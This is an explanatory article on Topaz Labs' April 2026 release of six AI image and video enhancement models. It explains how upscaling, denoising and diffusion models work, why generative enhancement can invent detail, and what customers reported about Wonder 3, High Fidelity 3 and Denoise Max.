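# Topaz Labs' April 2026 release of six image and video enhancement models

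## What Topaz Labs released in April 2026

Topaz Labs, a software company in the Dallas area of Texas, makes AI tools for enhancing pictures and videos, which means making them look cleaner, sharper or larger. On 28 April 2026 it announced six new models. Wonder 3, Denoise Max, Super Focus 3 and High Fidelity 3 work on still images, while Starlight Precise 2.5 and Astra 2 work on video. In its press release, *The Next-Gen Release April 2026* (2026), the company described the launch as the largest single release of AI models in its history.

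### The company

Topaz Labs (2026) dates its founding to 2005 and its first models to 2018. Dallas Innovates, a local business news site, says Feng "Albert" Yang, a former assistant professor at the Harbin Institute of Technology in China, started the company in his guest bedroom in 2006. Eric Yang was chief executive at the time of the April release.

Topaz Labs says it has millions of customers, including 20 of the world's 50 largest companies. Adobe, the maker of Photoshop, agreed to buy the company in June 2026 and completed the purchase in September. Adobe (2026) gave a more useful account of who uses the software, listing professional film-making, documentary restoration, social media, photography and archives. It named the studio Asteria Film Co and the filmmaker Robert Stone as customers. Subramaniam (2026), in *Adobe completes acquisition of Topaz Labs*, added broadcasters with archives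 of old game footage and people who want to bring AI-generated video up to a professional standard. She also said that Topaz Labs had won a 2025 Emmy Award for video technology. Hobbyists use the software too, on soft-focus family photographs or blurry shots of aeroplanes.

Customers can use the models through three desktop programs, Topaz Photo, Topaz Video and Topaz Gigapixel (which enlarges stills), and three browser applications, Astra, Bloom and Express. Other companies' software can also send pictures to Topaz Labs' servers and get the results back through a programming interface (API). Topaz Labs stopped selling permanent licences in September 2025 with *Topaz Photo v1.0.0* (2025), and has sold its applications by subscription since then.

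### Pixels, noise and blur

A digital picture is a grid of pixels, tiny squares that each hold one colour, usually as three numbers for red, green and blue. Resolution is the size of the grid. Photographers measure it in megapixels, or millions of pixels, and video makers use names such as 1080p and 4K. A 1080p frame is 1,920 pixels wide and 1,080 high, about 2 million in all, and a 4K frame is 3,840 by 2,160, about 8.3 million. 4K is the largest output Starlight Precise 2.5 can produce, according to Topaz Labs' *Starlight Precise 2.5/2.6*.

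Upscaling means producing an output with more pixels than the input. Doubling a photograph's width and height quadruples the number of pixels, so the original has values for only a quarter of the new pixels. At six times the width and height, it has values for one in 36. Software has to compute the rest. A simple method is to average neighbouring pixels, which enlarges the picture without adding detail. A file can therefore have a high resolution and very little detail. In *Topaz Photo v1.5.0-1.5.1* (2026), the release notes for the four image models, Topaz Labs lists "false resolution" among the faults that Wonder 3 should handle.

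Noise is the random speckle that a camera sensor adds to a picture, especially in low light. Some of it comes from light itself, because photons, the particles of light, arrive at irregular intervals. If a pixel collects N photons on average, the count in one exposure is typically off by about the square root of N. At 10,000 photons the error is about 100, or 1 percent, which is too small to notice, but at 100 photons it is about 10, or 10 percent, which makes an evenly lit grey wall look speckled. The sensor's electronics add more noise. Photographers use a high ISO setting to brighten pictures taken in the dark, but it brightens the speckle as well.

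Removing this speckle, called denoising, is hard because a strand of hair also appears in the file as a small difference between neighbouring pixels. A filter that smooths away speckle therefore tends to smooth away hair too. Where the noise is heavy, the file may contain no usable trace of the strand.

Blur occurs when the lens is out of focus or soft, or when the camera or subject moves during the exposure. Light from one point of the scene then spreads over many pixels and mixes with light from neighbouring points. Sharpening is meant to reduce blur. A simple sharpening filter raises the contrast along edges, which makes a picture look crisper but does not separate the mixed light. If the filter is too strong, it creates bright or dark outlines around objects, called halos.

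The amount of image data available for editing depends partly on the file type. A RAW file holds the sensor's readings more or less as the camera took them. For an ordinary JPEG, the camera's software has already adjusted the colours, suppressed some noise and discarded information to save space. A JPEG has 256 levels of brightness per colour, while a 14-bit RAW file has 16,384. Photographers who expect to edit heavily therefore tend to keep the RAW files.

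### Models, graphics cards and the cloud

The models in the release are neural networks. A neural network computes its output through a long series of multiplications and additions that use stored numbers called weights, which may number in the millions or billions. Developers find useful weights by training the network. For enhancement, they usually start with good pictures and make degraded copies by shrinking them, blurring them or adding noise. A training program runs each copy through the network, compares the output with the original, and adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce the difference. After many rounds, the network can turn degraded pictures into cleaner ones, including pictures it was not trained on.

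Topaz Labs describes most of the April models as generative. A generative model adds plausible new content, which may not match what was in front of the camera, whereas some other networks mainly filter what is already in the file. Both video models are diffusion models, a generative type trained to turn noise into pictures.

All this arithmetic is slow on a computer's main processor. A graphics card is much faster because it does thousands of simple calculations at the same time. It has its own memory, VRAM, which normally has to hold the weights, the picture and the intermediate results. A billion weights at two bytes each take up 2 gigabytes (GB), so VRAM limits which models a computer can run. The minimum for Wonder 3 on a Windows computer is 8 GB, according to Topaz Labs' guide, *Wonder*. For Starlight Precise 2.5 it is 12 GB, and Topaz Labs' *Topaz Video 1.4.0*, the release notes for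 the desktop version, recommends 16 to 24 GB.

Someone without such a card can use cloud rendering, in which the application sends the file to the company's servers, the model runs there, and the result comes back. Local processing runs the model on the user's own computer. The file stays on that computer, and the user can run the model as often as they like, but the computer may be busy for hours.

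Topaz Labs charges credits for cloud video rendering, while Topaz Photo subscribers have had free cloud rendering for several image models since September 2025, up to a maximum picture size. Topaz Labs' developer page *Astra 2* lists the price as one credit for 10 frames in 1080p or 6 frames in 4K. A minute of video at 24 frames per second has 1,440 frames, so it costs 144 credits in 1080p and 240 in 4K. In October 2026, the company offered its Topaz Studio subscription, which covers all its applications, at $69 a month or $399 a year. The subscription includes unlimited local rendering and 300 video credits a month, enough for about 75 seconds of 4K video from Astra 2 if the developer rate applies to those credits too.

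### The six models

| Model | Job | Intended input | Where it runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wonder 3 | Upscales, sharpens and denoises a picture in one step | Pictures of any size or quality, especially poor ones | Topaz Photo (local or cloud), Express, programming interface |
| Denoise Max | Removes heavy noise and fills in detail that the noise had hidden | High-resolution pictures with strong noise, such as RAW files shot in low light | Topaz Photo (local or cloud), Express, programming interface |
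| Super Focus 3 | Sharpens badly blurred pictures | Blurred or soft pictures that other sharpening tools could not fix | Topaz Photo (local or cloud), programming interface |
| High Fidelity 3 | Enlarges good pictures and keeps their texture | RAW files, smartphone photos and other detailed pictures above 6 megapixels | Topaz Photo (local), programming interface |
| Starlight Precise 2.5 | Upscales video to as much as 4K, with realistic skin, materials and text | Camera or AI-generated video of medium to high quality, 480p or better | Topaz Video (local or cloud), Astra, programming interface |
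| Astra 2 | Upscales video and adds new detail and texture to it | AI-generated or stylised video, wide shots | Astra and programming interface (cloud only) |

Topaz Labs' April release notes recommend Denoise Max for extreme noise, but *Image Models*, a guide to its web tools, recommends it for pictures with light noise or grain.

Topaz Labs uses the name Astra for both a web application, where customers upload video and choose a model, and a family of models that includes Astra 1 and its successor, Astra 2. Starlight Precise 2.5 runs in the application but is not an Astra model. The difference matters when restoring real footage, because Topaz Labs' *Astra*, the developers' page on the family, warns that its models can change objects and identity. A customer who "ran the clip through Astra" may have used a model meant to stay close to the footage or one meant to add to it.

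Topaz Labs announced the release on 28 April, but parts of it were already out. The four image models had arrived on 25 April in version 1.5.0 of Topaz Photo, and the company released version 1.5.1 two days later to fix faults that customers had reported. Topaz Labs' *The Precision Update* (2026) had introduced Starlight Precise 2.5 on 31 March. In April, the company added a version slightly different from the cloud one, which customers could run on their own computers. At first, it ran only on Windows computers with an Nvidia graphics card.

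Topaz Labs announced six models "across five applications", but the press release names only four: Topaz Photo, Express, Topaz Video and Astra. The fifth may be the programming interface or Bloom. StreamingMeme's *Topaz adds six AI models, including local video upscaling*, a news aggregator's summary of the launch, lists Bloom among the places where the image models were available, and one customer on the company's forum reported finding Wonder 3 there. On 30 April, the company told developers about six new models in the programming interface, but one was different. Topaz Labs' *Release — 4.30.2026* (2026) lists the four image models and Astra 2, but replaces Starlight Precise 2.5 with Hyperion, a model that converts ordinary video for screens with a wider range of brightness.

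### The company's two claims

In the press release, Eric Yang called the six models "both the largest and most technically advanced set of models we've released". He was comparing them with Topaz Labs' earlier releases, not with competitors' models. He did not explain whether "largest" referred to the number of models or the size of each one, but the headline's phrase "largest single release of AI models" suggests the number.

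The second claim is that the release brings large models to ordinary computers. Earlier in 2026, Topaz Labs launched NeuroStream, its proprietary method for running large models in little VRAM, which the company says reduces VRAM use by up to 95 percent. Yang argued that without NeuroStream, the heavy models in the release would have run only in the cloud, so customers would have had to pay for each use and rely on an internet connection. He called local use "crucial to the future of AI" for both professionals and consumers.

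The press release also says that six Topaz models now use NeuroStream. Four of them are from the April release. One is the desktop version of Starlight Precise 2.5, and the other three are image models that the Topaz Photo release notes list as running on Neuroserver, the software component that goes with NeuroStream. The remaining two must be older models, because Astra 2 runs only in the cloud and the release notes don't list the fourth image model, High Fidelity 3, as running on Neuroserver.

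## Recovering detail and inventing it

### Many scenes fit one picture

Blur, shrinking and noise all destroy information, and one formula describes the three together:

y = (x blurred, then reduced in size) + noise

Here x is the picture a perfect camera would have taken, and y is the file the user has. Enhancement software estimates x from y. Mathematicians call this an inverse problem because the software has to undo what the camera did.

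Many different scenes give the same y. Suppose a program shrinks a photograph by averaging each block of 2×2 pixels into one, and one of the new pixels has a brightness of 100 on a scale of 0 to 255. The four original values must add up to 400. About 8.75 million combinations of whole numbers do that, and there is no way to tell from the pixel alone which is more likely. Noise adds more candidates. If it can shift a pixel by three levels, a block that averaged 97 or 103 also fits.

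Most of these combinations would look like random speckle. Real photographs consist largely of smooth surfaces, edges and regular textures, and a network learns these regularities from its training pictures. Statisticians call this knowledge a prior. *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems* (Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues, 2026) uses "feasible set" for the realistic scenes that could have produced a given y. The set is far smaller than 8.75 million combinations per block, but it rarely contains only one scene.

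### What a sharp answer costs

Suppose only two candidates remain for the block. Either the top two pixels are dark and the bottom two are light (50, 50, 150, 150), or the other way round (150, 150, 50, 50). Both average 100, and they are equally likely. The software can return a flat grey block, one of the two edges, or a fainter edge. The usual measure of error is the squared difference per pixel.

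| Answer | Error if the top is dark | Error if the top is light | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat (100, 100, 100, 100) | 2,500 | 2,500 | 2,500 |
| Faint edge (75, 75, 125, 125) | 625 | 5,625 | 3,125 |
| Sharp edge (50, 50, 150, 150) | 0 | 10,000 | 5,000 |

The flat answer has the lowest average squared error, although it is always wrong because neither candidate contains a grey pixel. The sharp answer looks real and is exactly right half the time, but its average squared error is twice as large. Engineers usually report this error in decibels (dB) on a scale called PSNR, where higher is better, and doubling the error lowers PSNR by 3 dB. A network trained only to minimise squared error therefore moves towards the flat answer, and a photograph full of such averages looks blurred.

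Blau and Michaeli (2017), in *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff*, proved that this conflict is general. Their "distortion" is the average difference between the output and the true picture, so low distortion means high fidelity. Their "perceptual quality" is realism, meaning how closely a method's outputs, taken together, match the statistics of real photographs. Realism is perfect when even an ideal judge could do no better than chance at telling the outputs from real pictures. They showed that lowering the limit on a method's distortion never improves the best realism it can reach, and usually makes it worse.

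The result applies when the degradation loses information, so that no method can work out x from y without error. It holds for every measure of distortion, including those designed to imitate human vision, although the conflict tends to be milder for measures that capture what a picture shows. If the measure of realism is also convex, a common mathematical condition, the trade-off is steepest at the two ends, so the last small gain in realism requires a large loss of fidelity.

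Blau and Michaeli also proved that, for squared error, perfect realism can be achieved with at most twice the smallest possible error, the 3 dB in the example. Posterior sampling does this by drawing one scene at random from the feasible set, with likelier scenes drawn more often. *A Theory of the Distortion-Perception Tradeoff in Wasserstein Space* (2021) shows that other perfectly realistic methods often have smaller errors. With two equally likely edges, however, no perfectly realistic method has a smaller error than posterior sampling. In an image-compression experiment in *Fast Training-free Perceptual Image Compression* (2025), the gains in realism began to level off once PSNR had fallen by about 3 dB.

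*Flow Map Denoisers* (2026) gives the exact curve for squared error as D = D* + (P* − P)². D* is the smallest possible error, P* is how far the averaged answer lies from realism, and P is how far from realism the chosen answer may lie. In the table, D* is 2,500 and P* is 50. The faint edge lies halfway, at P = 25, where the error is 2,500 + 625 = 3,125. The first half of the way to a sharp picture adds 625 to the error and the second half adds 1,875, so a cautious setting can add a good deal of realism with a relatively small increase in error.

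Choosing the single most probable scene does not solve the problem either. Blau and Michaeli tried it on noisy grids of small squares, where ten squares in eleven held a handwritten digit and the rest were blank. As they raised the noise, this rule returned more blanks. All blanks are identical, so a blank square is more probable than any particular handwritten 7, even though digits are ten times as common.

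A new model can still have both lower distortion and higher realism than an old one, because the limit constrains only methods that are close to it. When Blau and Michaeli plotted 16 upscaling methods, they found none that combined very low distortion with very high realism, but some methods were worse than others on both. The theorem is also about averages over many pictures, so a single output can be both sharp and correct, as the sharp edge is half the time.

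### How a diffusion model settles on one scene

To train a diffusion model, developers add noise of varying strength to clean pictures and train a network to estimate the clean picture from the noisy one. For enhancement, the network also receives the degraded input y. To enhance a picture, the program starts from pure random noise, uses the network to estimate the clean picture, moves a small step towards that estimate, and repeats at a slightly lower noise level, usually for tens of steps.

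In the two-edge example, the starting noise doesn't indicate which edge is right, so the network's first estimate is close to flat grey. After a few steps, the picture by chance looks slightly more like one of the edges. The next estimate then favours that edge, and further steps strengthen it until the picture has one sharp edge. A different random start would have produced the other edge half the time.

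According to *High-Perceptual Quality JPEG Decoding via Posterior Sampling* (2022), only posterior sampling can produce output that is both fully consistent with the input and perfectly realistic, so the randomness is necessary. A method that always gave the same output for the same input would put the dark half on top in every ambiguous block, and a judge who saw enough outputs would notice.

Jin, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination-Aware Diffusion Sampling for Inverse Problems via Robust Prior Updates*, examined where false content enters. Each step of the diffusion methods they studied has two parts. One moves the picture towards realistic pictures in general, and the other moves it towards pictures that fit y. The first part can introduce false content that the second cannot always remove. For example, both edges average to 100, so comparing them with y gives no reason to correct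 the wrong one.

They tested this account by making the first part more stable without changing the rule for fitting y. On portraits with a quarter of the picture masked out, human judges preferred the modified method in about 92 percent of the comparisons that had a winner, and in 91 percent when they could also see the original. On blurred pictures of everyday subjects, many comparisons ended in ties, so the benefit may be largest when the input contains the least information.

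Video enhancement is very slow when it takes tens of passes through a large network. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) reduced the number to one in *SeedVR2*. They started with SeedVR, an earlier video model, running at 64 steps, and used a technique called distillation to train a copy to do in one step what the original did in two. They then repeated the process with each new copy, halving the number of steps six times to get from 64 to one. Models distilled this way often produce blurry results with fewer than about eight steps, so adversarial training followed. In this stage, a second network learns to tell the first one's outputs from real video, while the first learns to produce outputs that the second cannot tell from real video. The two networks have about 16 billion weights in total.

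Wang and colleagues balanced adversarial training, which rewards realism, with two penalties for departing from the true video. They found that large penalties improved fidelity but left the picture slightly too smooth, so they cut the weight of both to a tenth for the final model. Developers of a generative model therefore choose a point on Blau and Michaeli's curve, even if they don't tell customers which one.

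Using a single step reduced quality only slightly. Three experts compared outputs for 50 clips, on a scale from 0 (no preference) to 100 (one side won every time). The 50-step SeedVR led the large version of SeedVR2 by only 2 points on fidelity and 10 on visual quality, and the small version of SeedVR2 beat both on visual quality. *FlashVSR* (Zhuang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes a newer distilled video model that processes about 17 frames of 768×1408 pixels per second on one data-centre graphics card, roughly 12 times as fast as the small SeedVR2.

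On SeedVR2's download page, Wang and colleagues warn that the model may fail on badly degraded video. They also say it tends to generate too much detail when the input is only lightly degraded, which sometimes leaves the result oversharpened.

### What counts as invented detail

Invented detail is detail that looks like part of the scene but was not in it. If the true block is (50, 50, 150, 150), a flat grey answer is blur, because it loses the edge without putting anything false in its place. The answer (150, 150, 50, 50) is invented detail. Over-smoothing removes detail that was still present in y, as when a denoiser erases a visible strand of hair. An artifact is a visible trace of the processing, such as a halo or a repeating pattern.

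Researchers define hallucination differently. Jin and colleagues exclude blur and missing texture, but include conspicuous artifacts as one type and plausible falsehoods as another. *VHA* (Ryou, Ha and colleagues, 2026) also counts the loss of real content. Hallucination rates from different studies are therefore hard to compare. Plausible falsehoods are the worst type for viewers, because a well-drawn eyelash, unlike a halo, gives them no reason to doubt it.

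Detail is recovered if every scene in the feasible set contains it, even when all the pixels that show it are new. If only some of the scenes contain it, the software has guessed. A correct guess is not invented detail, but the file did not establish that the detail was there, and the user cannot tell a correct guess from a wrong one by looking.

Iagaru and colleagues put a limit on how large a wrong guess can be. They call a method consistent if its output, blurred and shrunk again, matches y to within the noise. If the noise can change a pixel of y by at most three levels, then the true scene and the output, once blurred and shrunk, are each within three levels of y and so within six of each other. A consistent upscaler therefore cannot put a black car on a pale, empty road if the car would have covered several pixels of the input, but it can put the wrong characters on the number plate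 of a car that was there.

They also proved that some invention is unavoidable. For some scenes, a consistent method that gives nearly the same answer every time will invent details up to half as large as the greatest difference between two members of the feasible set. Better evidence can remove this limit, though better training does not. For *UltraZoom*, Ma, Jayaram and colleagues (2025) photographed objects whole and in close-up with a phone, then trained a model on the close-ups to enlarge the full view by 6 to 30 times. In a test, 17 people chose its texture as the most consistent with the real close-up 79 percent of the time, against 12 percent for the next best of three other methods. The weave of a cloth came from the real close-ups, but the exact position of each thread outside them was still a guess. Despite its convincing texture, UltraZoom matched its own input less closely than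 two of the three other methods did.

### Scoring hallucination

In *Hallucination Score*, Ren, Goyal and colleagues (2025) tried to measure invented detail in pictures enlarged by a factor of four. They gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that can process images, the small input, the enlarged output and the true original, and asked it to rate the output from 1 (severe hallucination) to 5 (little or none). They told it to treat changes of meaning and jarring details as serious, but to tolerate new texture that a person would not notice as out of place. To check the ratings, they had 11 people score 276 outputs from three diffusion models. GPT-4o's scores differed from the human average by about as much as an individual rater's did.

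The team then scored 3,000 enlarged pictures per method. MUSIQ, in the last column, is an automatic rating of how good a picture looks, computed without the original.

| Method | Type | Mean score (5 is best) | Outputs rated 1 or 2 | MUSIQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bicubic | Fixed formula | 4.67 | not given | 19.9 |
| Swin2SR | Non-generative network | 3.38 | 19.3% | 44.4 |
| StableSR | Diffusion model | 3.36 | 24.9% | 65.9 |
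| SeeSR | Diffusion model | 2.99 | 37.9% | 68.7 |
| PASD | Diffusion model | 2.45 | 56.5% | 65.5 |

Bicubic enlargement, which computes each new pixel from its neighbours, looks bad but invents almost nothing. PASD scored more than three times as high on MUSIQ, which rates an image without comparing it to the original, but more than half of PASD's outputs contained considerable or severe hallucination. A high score on such a measure therefore doesn't rule out invented detail. Swin2SR is not generative, yet on average it did only slightly better than StableSR.

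Ren and colleagues also retrained SeeSR to keep the content of its outputs closer to the originals. Its mean score rose from 2.99 to 3.85 and its MUSIQ rating rose slightly, while PSNR fell by 0.7 dB. So developers can reduce the worst inventions without making pictures look worse. But they acknowledge that their method helps only with visually implausible hallucinations and that plausible ones may remain. The score also requires the original, so the owner of a damaged family photograph cannot use it.

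Ryou and colleagues ran a larger check, with 200 people and 540 outputs from six generative methods. They had a language model write questions about the original and the output, such as what text is on a sign or what a surface is made of, and measured how well each picture supported the answers. These scores had a correlation of 0.62 with human ratings of hallucination, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The correlation was 0.66 for a small network trained to predict the scores, and 0.54 for Ren and colleagues' instructions, though with a smaller model in place of GPT-4o. It was 0.16 for PSNR and 0.08 for LPIPS, a popular measure of visual similarity. Automatic scores can therefore be used to rank methods, but they are not accurate enough to confirm that a single picture is free of hallucination.

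### Grass, pores, faces and number plates

When an upscaler processes a lawn that has turned into a green smear, it draws thousands of blades of grass, hardly any of which match a real one. By the definition, they are all invented. But the viewer normally learns only that there was grass of a certain length and colour, and the smear may well support that. Ren and colleagues would score such a picture well, but a botanist should not use it to identify the species.

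Skin pores are mostly the same case in a holiday portrait. But people also judge age and health from skin texture, and a mole or a scar can identify someone. A model that adds average pores to a blurred cheek may make the person look ten years older or remove a scar, and the result will still look like ordinary skin.

Someone who enhances a picture of their own sister will notice if her eyes are wrong, but they have nothing to compare a passer-by's face with. Any realistic face will look right to them, even if the output shows a person who does not exist. Ren and colleagues warn that generative upscalers can change a face into a different identity. Their definition depends on whether people recognise a detail as anomalous, which works when raters have the original beside the output. Without the original, raters have no reason to recognise a realistic false face as anomalous.

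Small errors matter on a number plate, even when they affect very few pixels. Ryou and colleagues show an enlarged picture in which a generative model distorted the digit 8, a change that barely affects PSNR. If a model gets each character right 90 percent of the time, and the errors are independent, it will get all seven characters of a plate right only 48 percent of the time. Plates are still well suited to real recovery, because each character is one of only a few dozen in a known typeface. If only one of them fits the blur, the software has recovered it. If both a 3 and an 8 fit, the software should list both, but a diffusion model returns one crisp digit. A blurred digit would at least have shown the reader that the character was uncertain, which matters most when the picture is used as evidence.

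### Don't cameras do this already?

Defenders of enhancement can argue that no digital photograph is a pure record, and that a generative upscaler just does more of the processing that cameras already do. On most colour sensors, each pixel sits behind a red, green or blue filter and measures only that colour. Software computes the other two from neighbouring pixels, so two thirds of the colour values in an ordinary photograph are estimates. Camera software also suppresses noise and sharpens edges before it saves a JPEG.

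Computed pixels are not a fault in themselves, as the objection says, but it matters what the software computes them from. Ordinary interpolation applies a fixed rule to nearby measurements, so its result does not depend on any other photograph. It can blur an edge or produce false colours on a fine pattern, but it cannot add a face. A generative model fills the gaps with what was common in its training pictures. Ryou and colleagues found that bicubic enlargement, a form of interpolation, scored better than most of the generative methods they tested, and they explain that this is because it does not synthesise new fine detail.

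Cameras can also invent detail. Ren and colleagues, most of whom work for the phone maker Samsung, say generative upscalers are not yet trustworthy enough for digital zoom. A phone that used one would raise the same doubts as a desktop program, and its owner might have no unprocessed file to compare with the result.

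## The four image models

Most public information about how the four image models work comes from Topaz Labs' release notes, manuals and developer pages. User reports come mainly from the company's forum, where people whose software has just failed have more reason to post than people whose pictures came out well. The reports can therefore show that a fault exists, but not how common it is.

### High Fidelity 3

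High Fidelity 3 is for enlarging pictures that are already good, such as a sharp photograph that has to fill a poster. High Fidelity 2 had the same purpose, but Topaz Labs acknowledges that it produced repetitive patterns in leaves and grass and made skin either too smooth or too harsh. *Topaz Gigapixel v1.2.0* (2026), the company's notes for the 7 May release that added the new model to Gigapixel, gives the example of a photograph of a flag. High Fidelity 2 removed the noise from the sky but left it on the flag, and slightly blurred the flag's details. High Fidelity 3 keeps the noise consistent across the picture, so photographers who don't want it should remove it before enlarging.

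The new model has two parts. One analyses the picture as a whole and block by block, and the other uses that analysis to upscale the picture. Analysing the whole picture should help because a small block is often ambiguous. A patch of fine green speckle could be grass, moss or a woollen jumper, and the rest of the picture usually makes clear which. Topaz Labs says its earlier models struggled at large enlargements. It doesn't explain what form the new model's analysis takes.

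Topaz Labs classes High Fidelity 3 as non-generative in its *Core Models* guide, although its release notes describe the model as "generating realistic detail". A non-generative model can still invent detail, as Ren and colleagues' results for Swin2SR showed.

The desktop programs have a strength slider. Software developers get two settings, according to Topaz Labs' *High Fidelity 3*. "Recovery strength" controls how strongly the model brings out fine detail, and "opacity" blends the result with a standard enlargement of the original. Lowering the opacity is the simplest way to limit the model's changes. The programming interface accepts and produces images of up to 256 megapixels, so a 24-megapixel photograph can grow to about 3.2 times its width and height.

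Topaz Labs promised that High Fidelity 3 would produce crisper images than earlier High Fidelity models, but several customers found its results less crisp. On Topaz Labs' forum, one reported that the strength started at 75 for every picture, and that even at 1 the result was smoother than High Fidelity 2's. Others called the output flat or said that it destroyed detail. These posts came after the 27 April hotfix, but there were similar complaints before it, and Topaz Labs lists no change to High Fidelity 3 in that hotfix. In the Gigapixel notes, the company acknowledged that the default strength was too high and recommended starting at 50.

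The most careful user test is by rcoquet, in the thread *Reported* on the same forum. On a sharp picture about 1,900 pixels wide, High Fidelity 3 added far less fine texture than High Fidelity 2 and came out slightly softer than a plain resize. If the picture had the usual 4:3 shape of that camera's sensor, it had about 2.7 megapixels, less than half the recommended minimum. Another customer explained that version 3 refines existing detail while version 2 adds more, and rcoquet accepted this. But that explanation doesn't account for why strengths of 15 and 30 produced identical files, apparently because the slider did nothing in rcoquet's copy of Gigapixel.

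### Wonder 3

Wonder 3 denoises, sharpens and upscales in one step, and is mainly for rescuing poor pictures. Topaz Labs says it corrects problems in two earlier versions. Wonder 1 sometimes over-processed pictures until they looked artificial, while Wonder 2 did too little for pictures with hardly any detail. In its developer notes, Topaz Labs adds that Wonder 2 often left skin looking "plasticky" in difficult cases.

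One such difficulty is false resolution, which arises, for example, when someone enlarges a small picture and saves it. According to Photo Rumors' *The latest Topaz Labs updates* (2026), Topaz Photo had just gained a separate model that detects such files and corrects them before upscaling. Topaz Labs says Wonder 3 handles difficult cases without extra controls.

The company calls Wonder 3 generative but discloses little else about its design. More is known about Wonder 2 because a customer whose copy stopped working posted the error log. The program had been trying to load a file labelled "DiT" and "7b". DiT is the usual abbreviation for diffusion transformer, a diffusion model that divides an image into patches and relates each patch to the others, and 7b normally means 7 billion weights. In a press release on 12 June, Topaz Labs (2026) included Wonder 2, Denoise Max and Super Focus 3 among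 its "large diffusion-based image models". Wonder 3 is probably of the same type, since the company says it built it by continuing to improve Wonder 2.

Wonder 3 has two controls, scale and enhancement strength. Topaz Labs says enhancement strength determines "how generative the model is", and its manual recommends Low for staying closest to the source, High for badly degraded pictures or large enlargements such as 6×, and Medium for cases in between. Wonder 3.5, the next version, has the same setting. *Enhancement strength*, a guide by Runware, which resells access to the models, describes moving it from low to high as "inventing more texture" rather than sharpening the same pixels harder.

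If the software detects little detail in a picture, it sets the strength automatically. This is convenient, but the less detail a picture has, the more possible originals it could have come from. The automatic setting can therefore make the model invent the most detail when it has little evidence of what the original looked like. When accuracy matters, it's worth checking which level the software chose.

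A higher level doesn't always give a better picture. Bin Sun, a researcher at Topaz Labs, tested a customer's file and found that Medium preserved more detail than High, which might be denoising too strongly. In the same exchange on the company's forum, Sun said Low is for better-quality pictures that need only subtle improvement at their original size or twice that.

Topaz Labs promotes Wonder 3 on its product page for pictures of any resolution. But according to the manual, changes to RAW or high-resolution files at the Low setting will "generally be minimal", and support staff told one customer that Wonder was not suited to a large, high-resolution picture. The model has no preview. Local output is limited to 192 megapixels, and cloud rendering was limited to 100 megapixels at launch.

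### Wonder 3 before and after the hotfix

Wonder 3 got a poor reception when Topaz Labs released version 1.5.0 of Topaz Photo on 25 April. On Topaz Labs' forum, customers complained of plastic faces, smoothed-over details and patterns of noise that reminded them of the company's early upscalers. Several went back to Wonder 2 or tried to, but the update had stopped it from running on some Windows computers. A few customers were more positive. One had "really good results in some photos" but noise patterns in others, and suspected a fault.

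A Windows customer with a fast graphics card reported on Topaz Labs' forum that the Low and High settings produced identical pictures, pixel for pixel. Sun examined the files and replied that both looked like the Low setting. The same picture processed at High on Sun's Mac looked much better, and the customer agreed. Windows users who chose High for a badly damaged picture had therefore probably been judging the results of Low. On 27 April, Topaz Labs (2026) confirmed a bug in the Windows version. The same day, it released version 1.5.1, which made the setting work and improved the local quality of Wonder 3, Denoise Max and Super Focus 3.

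The bug makes most early verdicts from Windows users poor evidence about the finished model, but it cannot explain every complaint. A customer with a Mac Mini, who used only cloud rendering, also found the output over-processed before the hotfix. This customer's picture led Sun to conclude that High might be denoising too strongly.

Black borders had a different cause and appeared only with decimal scales, so 2× worked and 1.5× did not. A customer who asked the cloud version to enlarge a picture by 1.95 got it back at its original size, with black filling the rest of the frame, which would be about three quarters of the output. Version 1.5.1 did not fix the problem, because the error was on the company's servers. Staff first recommended whole-number scales and then corrected the servers. The customer who had pursued the matter confirmed on Topaz Labs' forum that 1.5× and 2.5× now worked.

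Sun said on Topaz Labs' forum that the initial release of Wonder 3 had tended to over-smooth very small photographs, and that the company had since fixed this. Sun was replying to a customer who had praised the model's results on manga (Japanese comics), and asked whether those results came from before or after the latest patch. The over-smoothing happened to suit manga, in which large areas are meant to be flat. The customer kept a copy of the old files and suggested separate versions for manga and photographs.

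That customer had already installed 1.5.1, but Sun believed the results came from the unpatched model. The program's version number therefore doesn't reliably show which version of the model produced a picture, and comparisons people posted in those weeks may involve different models under the same name.

Reports after the hotfix are more favourable but still mixed. One customer called Wonder 3 the best model they knew for getting the context of a picture right. Another wrote on Topaz Labs' forum that High could be "very intense" but sometimes saved pictures that no other model could. Someone else liked how it drew rimless glasses, which the company's separate face models often got wrong. In May, a Gigapixel user called its picture of a cat "amazing" and noted that the model had even added photographic grain to the background.

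Customers also reported halos at the High setting and slight stubble near a girl's ear. One customer wrote on Topaz Labs' forum that the model was great on faces and hair in phone photos but garbled text and sometimes changed the shape of small symbols. On painted comic art, it added patches of coarse grain that resembled a bad scan. Several people still preferred Wonder 2 in the cloud for small old photographs.

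After the hotfix, a customer posted a group photograph with a clock in it, which Wonder 2 and Wonder 3 drew in two different shapes. The customer found this funny, but at least one shape must be wrong, and the outputs don't show which. The same customer preferred Medium to High, because Medium left slight noise on the faces while High made them look like plastic.

The local and cloud versions don't give identical results. Sun said the cloud version might be slightly better, especially at Low and Medium, because the local one has to save memory and time. A bird photographer found that the local version oversharpened a bird's belly and produced halos around it, but another customer preferred the local version of High to the cloud version. Sun promised the next release would make High less aggressive and improve Low and Medium.

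### Denoise Max

Topaz Labs' *Denoise Non-RAW*, the manual for the Denoise tool, describes four models for pictures with different amounts of noise.

| Model | Recommended for | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Low to medium noise, phone pictures, cameras that already remove noise | May leave noise behind |
| Strong | Medium to high noise, low-light pictures | Loses some texture |
| Extreme | Very high noise or heavy compression | Loses fine detail |
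| Max | Extreme noise, where the others cannot recover detail | Slower, and adds new detail |

Denoise Max is Topaz Labs' first generative denoiser. The company's older models can remove heavy noise but tend to leave the picture soft, because the noise has destroyed the fine detail. Topaz Labs says an ordinary denoiser has nothing from which to recover this detail, whereas Denoise Max reconstructs it from the context of the whole picture. Context can narrow the possibilities, since a blurred patch between a nose and a mouth is almost certainly skin. But if the noise has left no trace of a particular eyelash, a generative model can't recover it either, so it generates a likely one.

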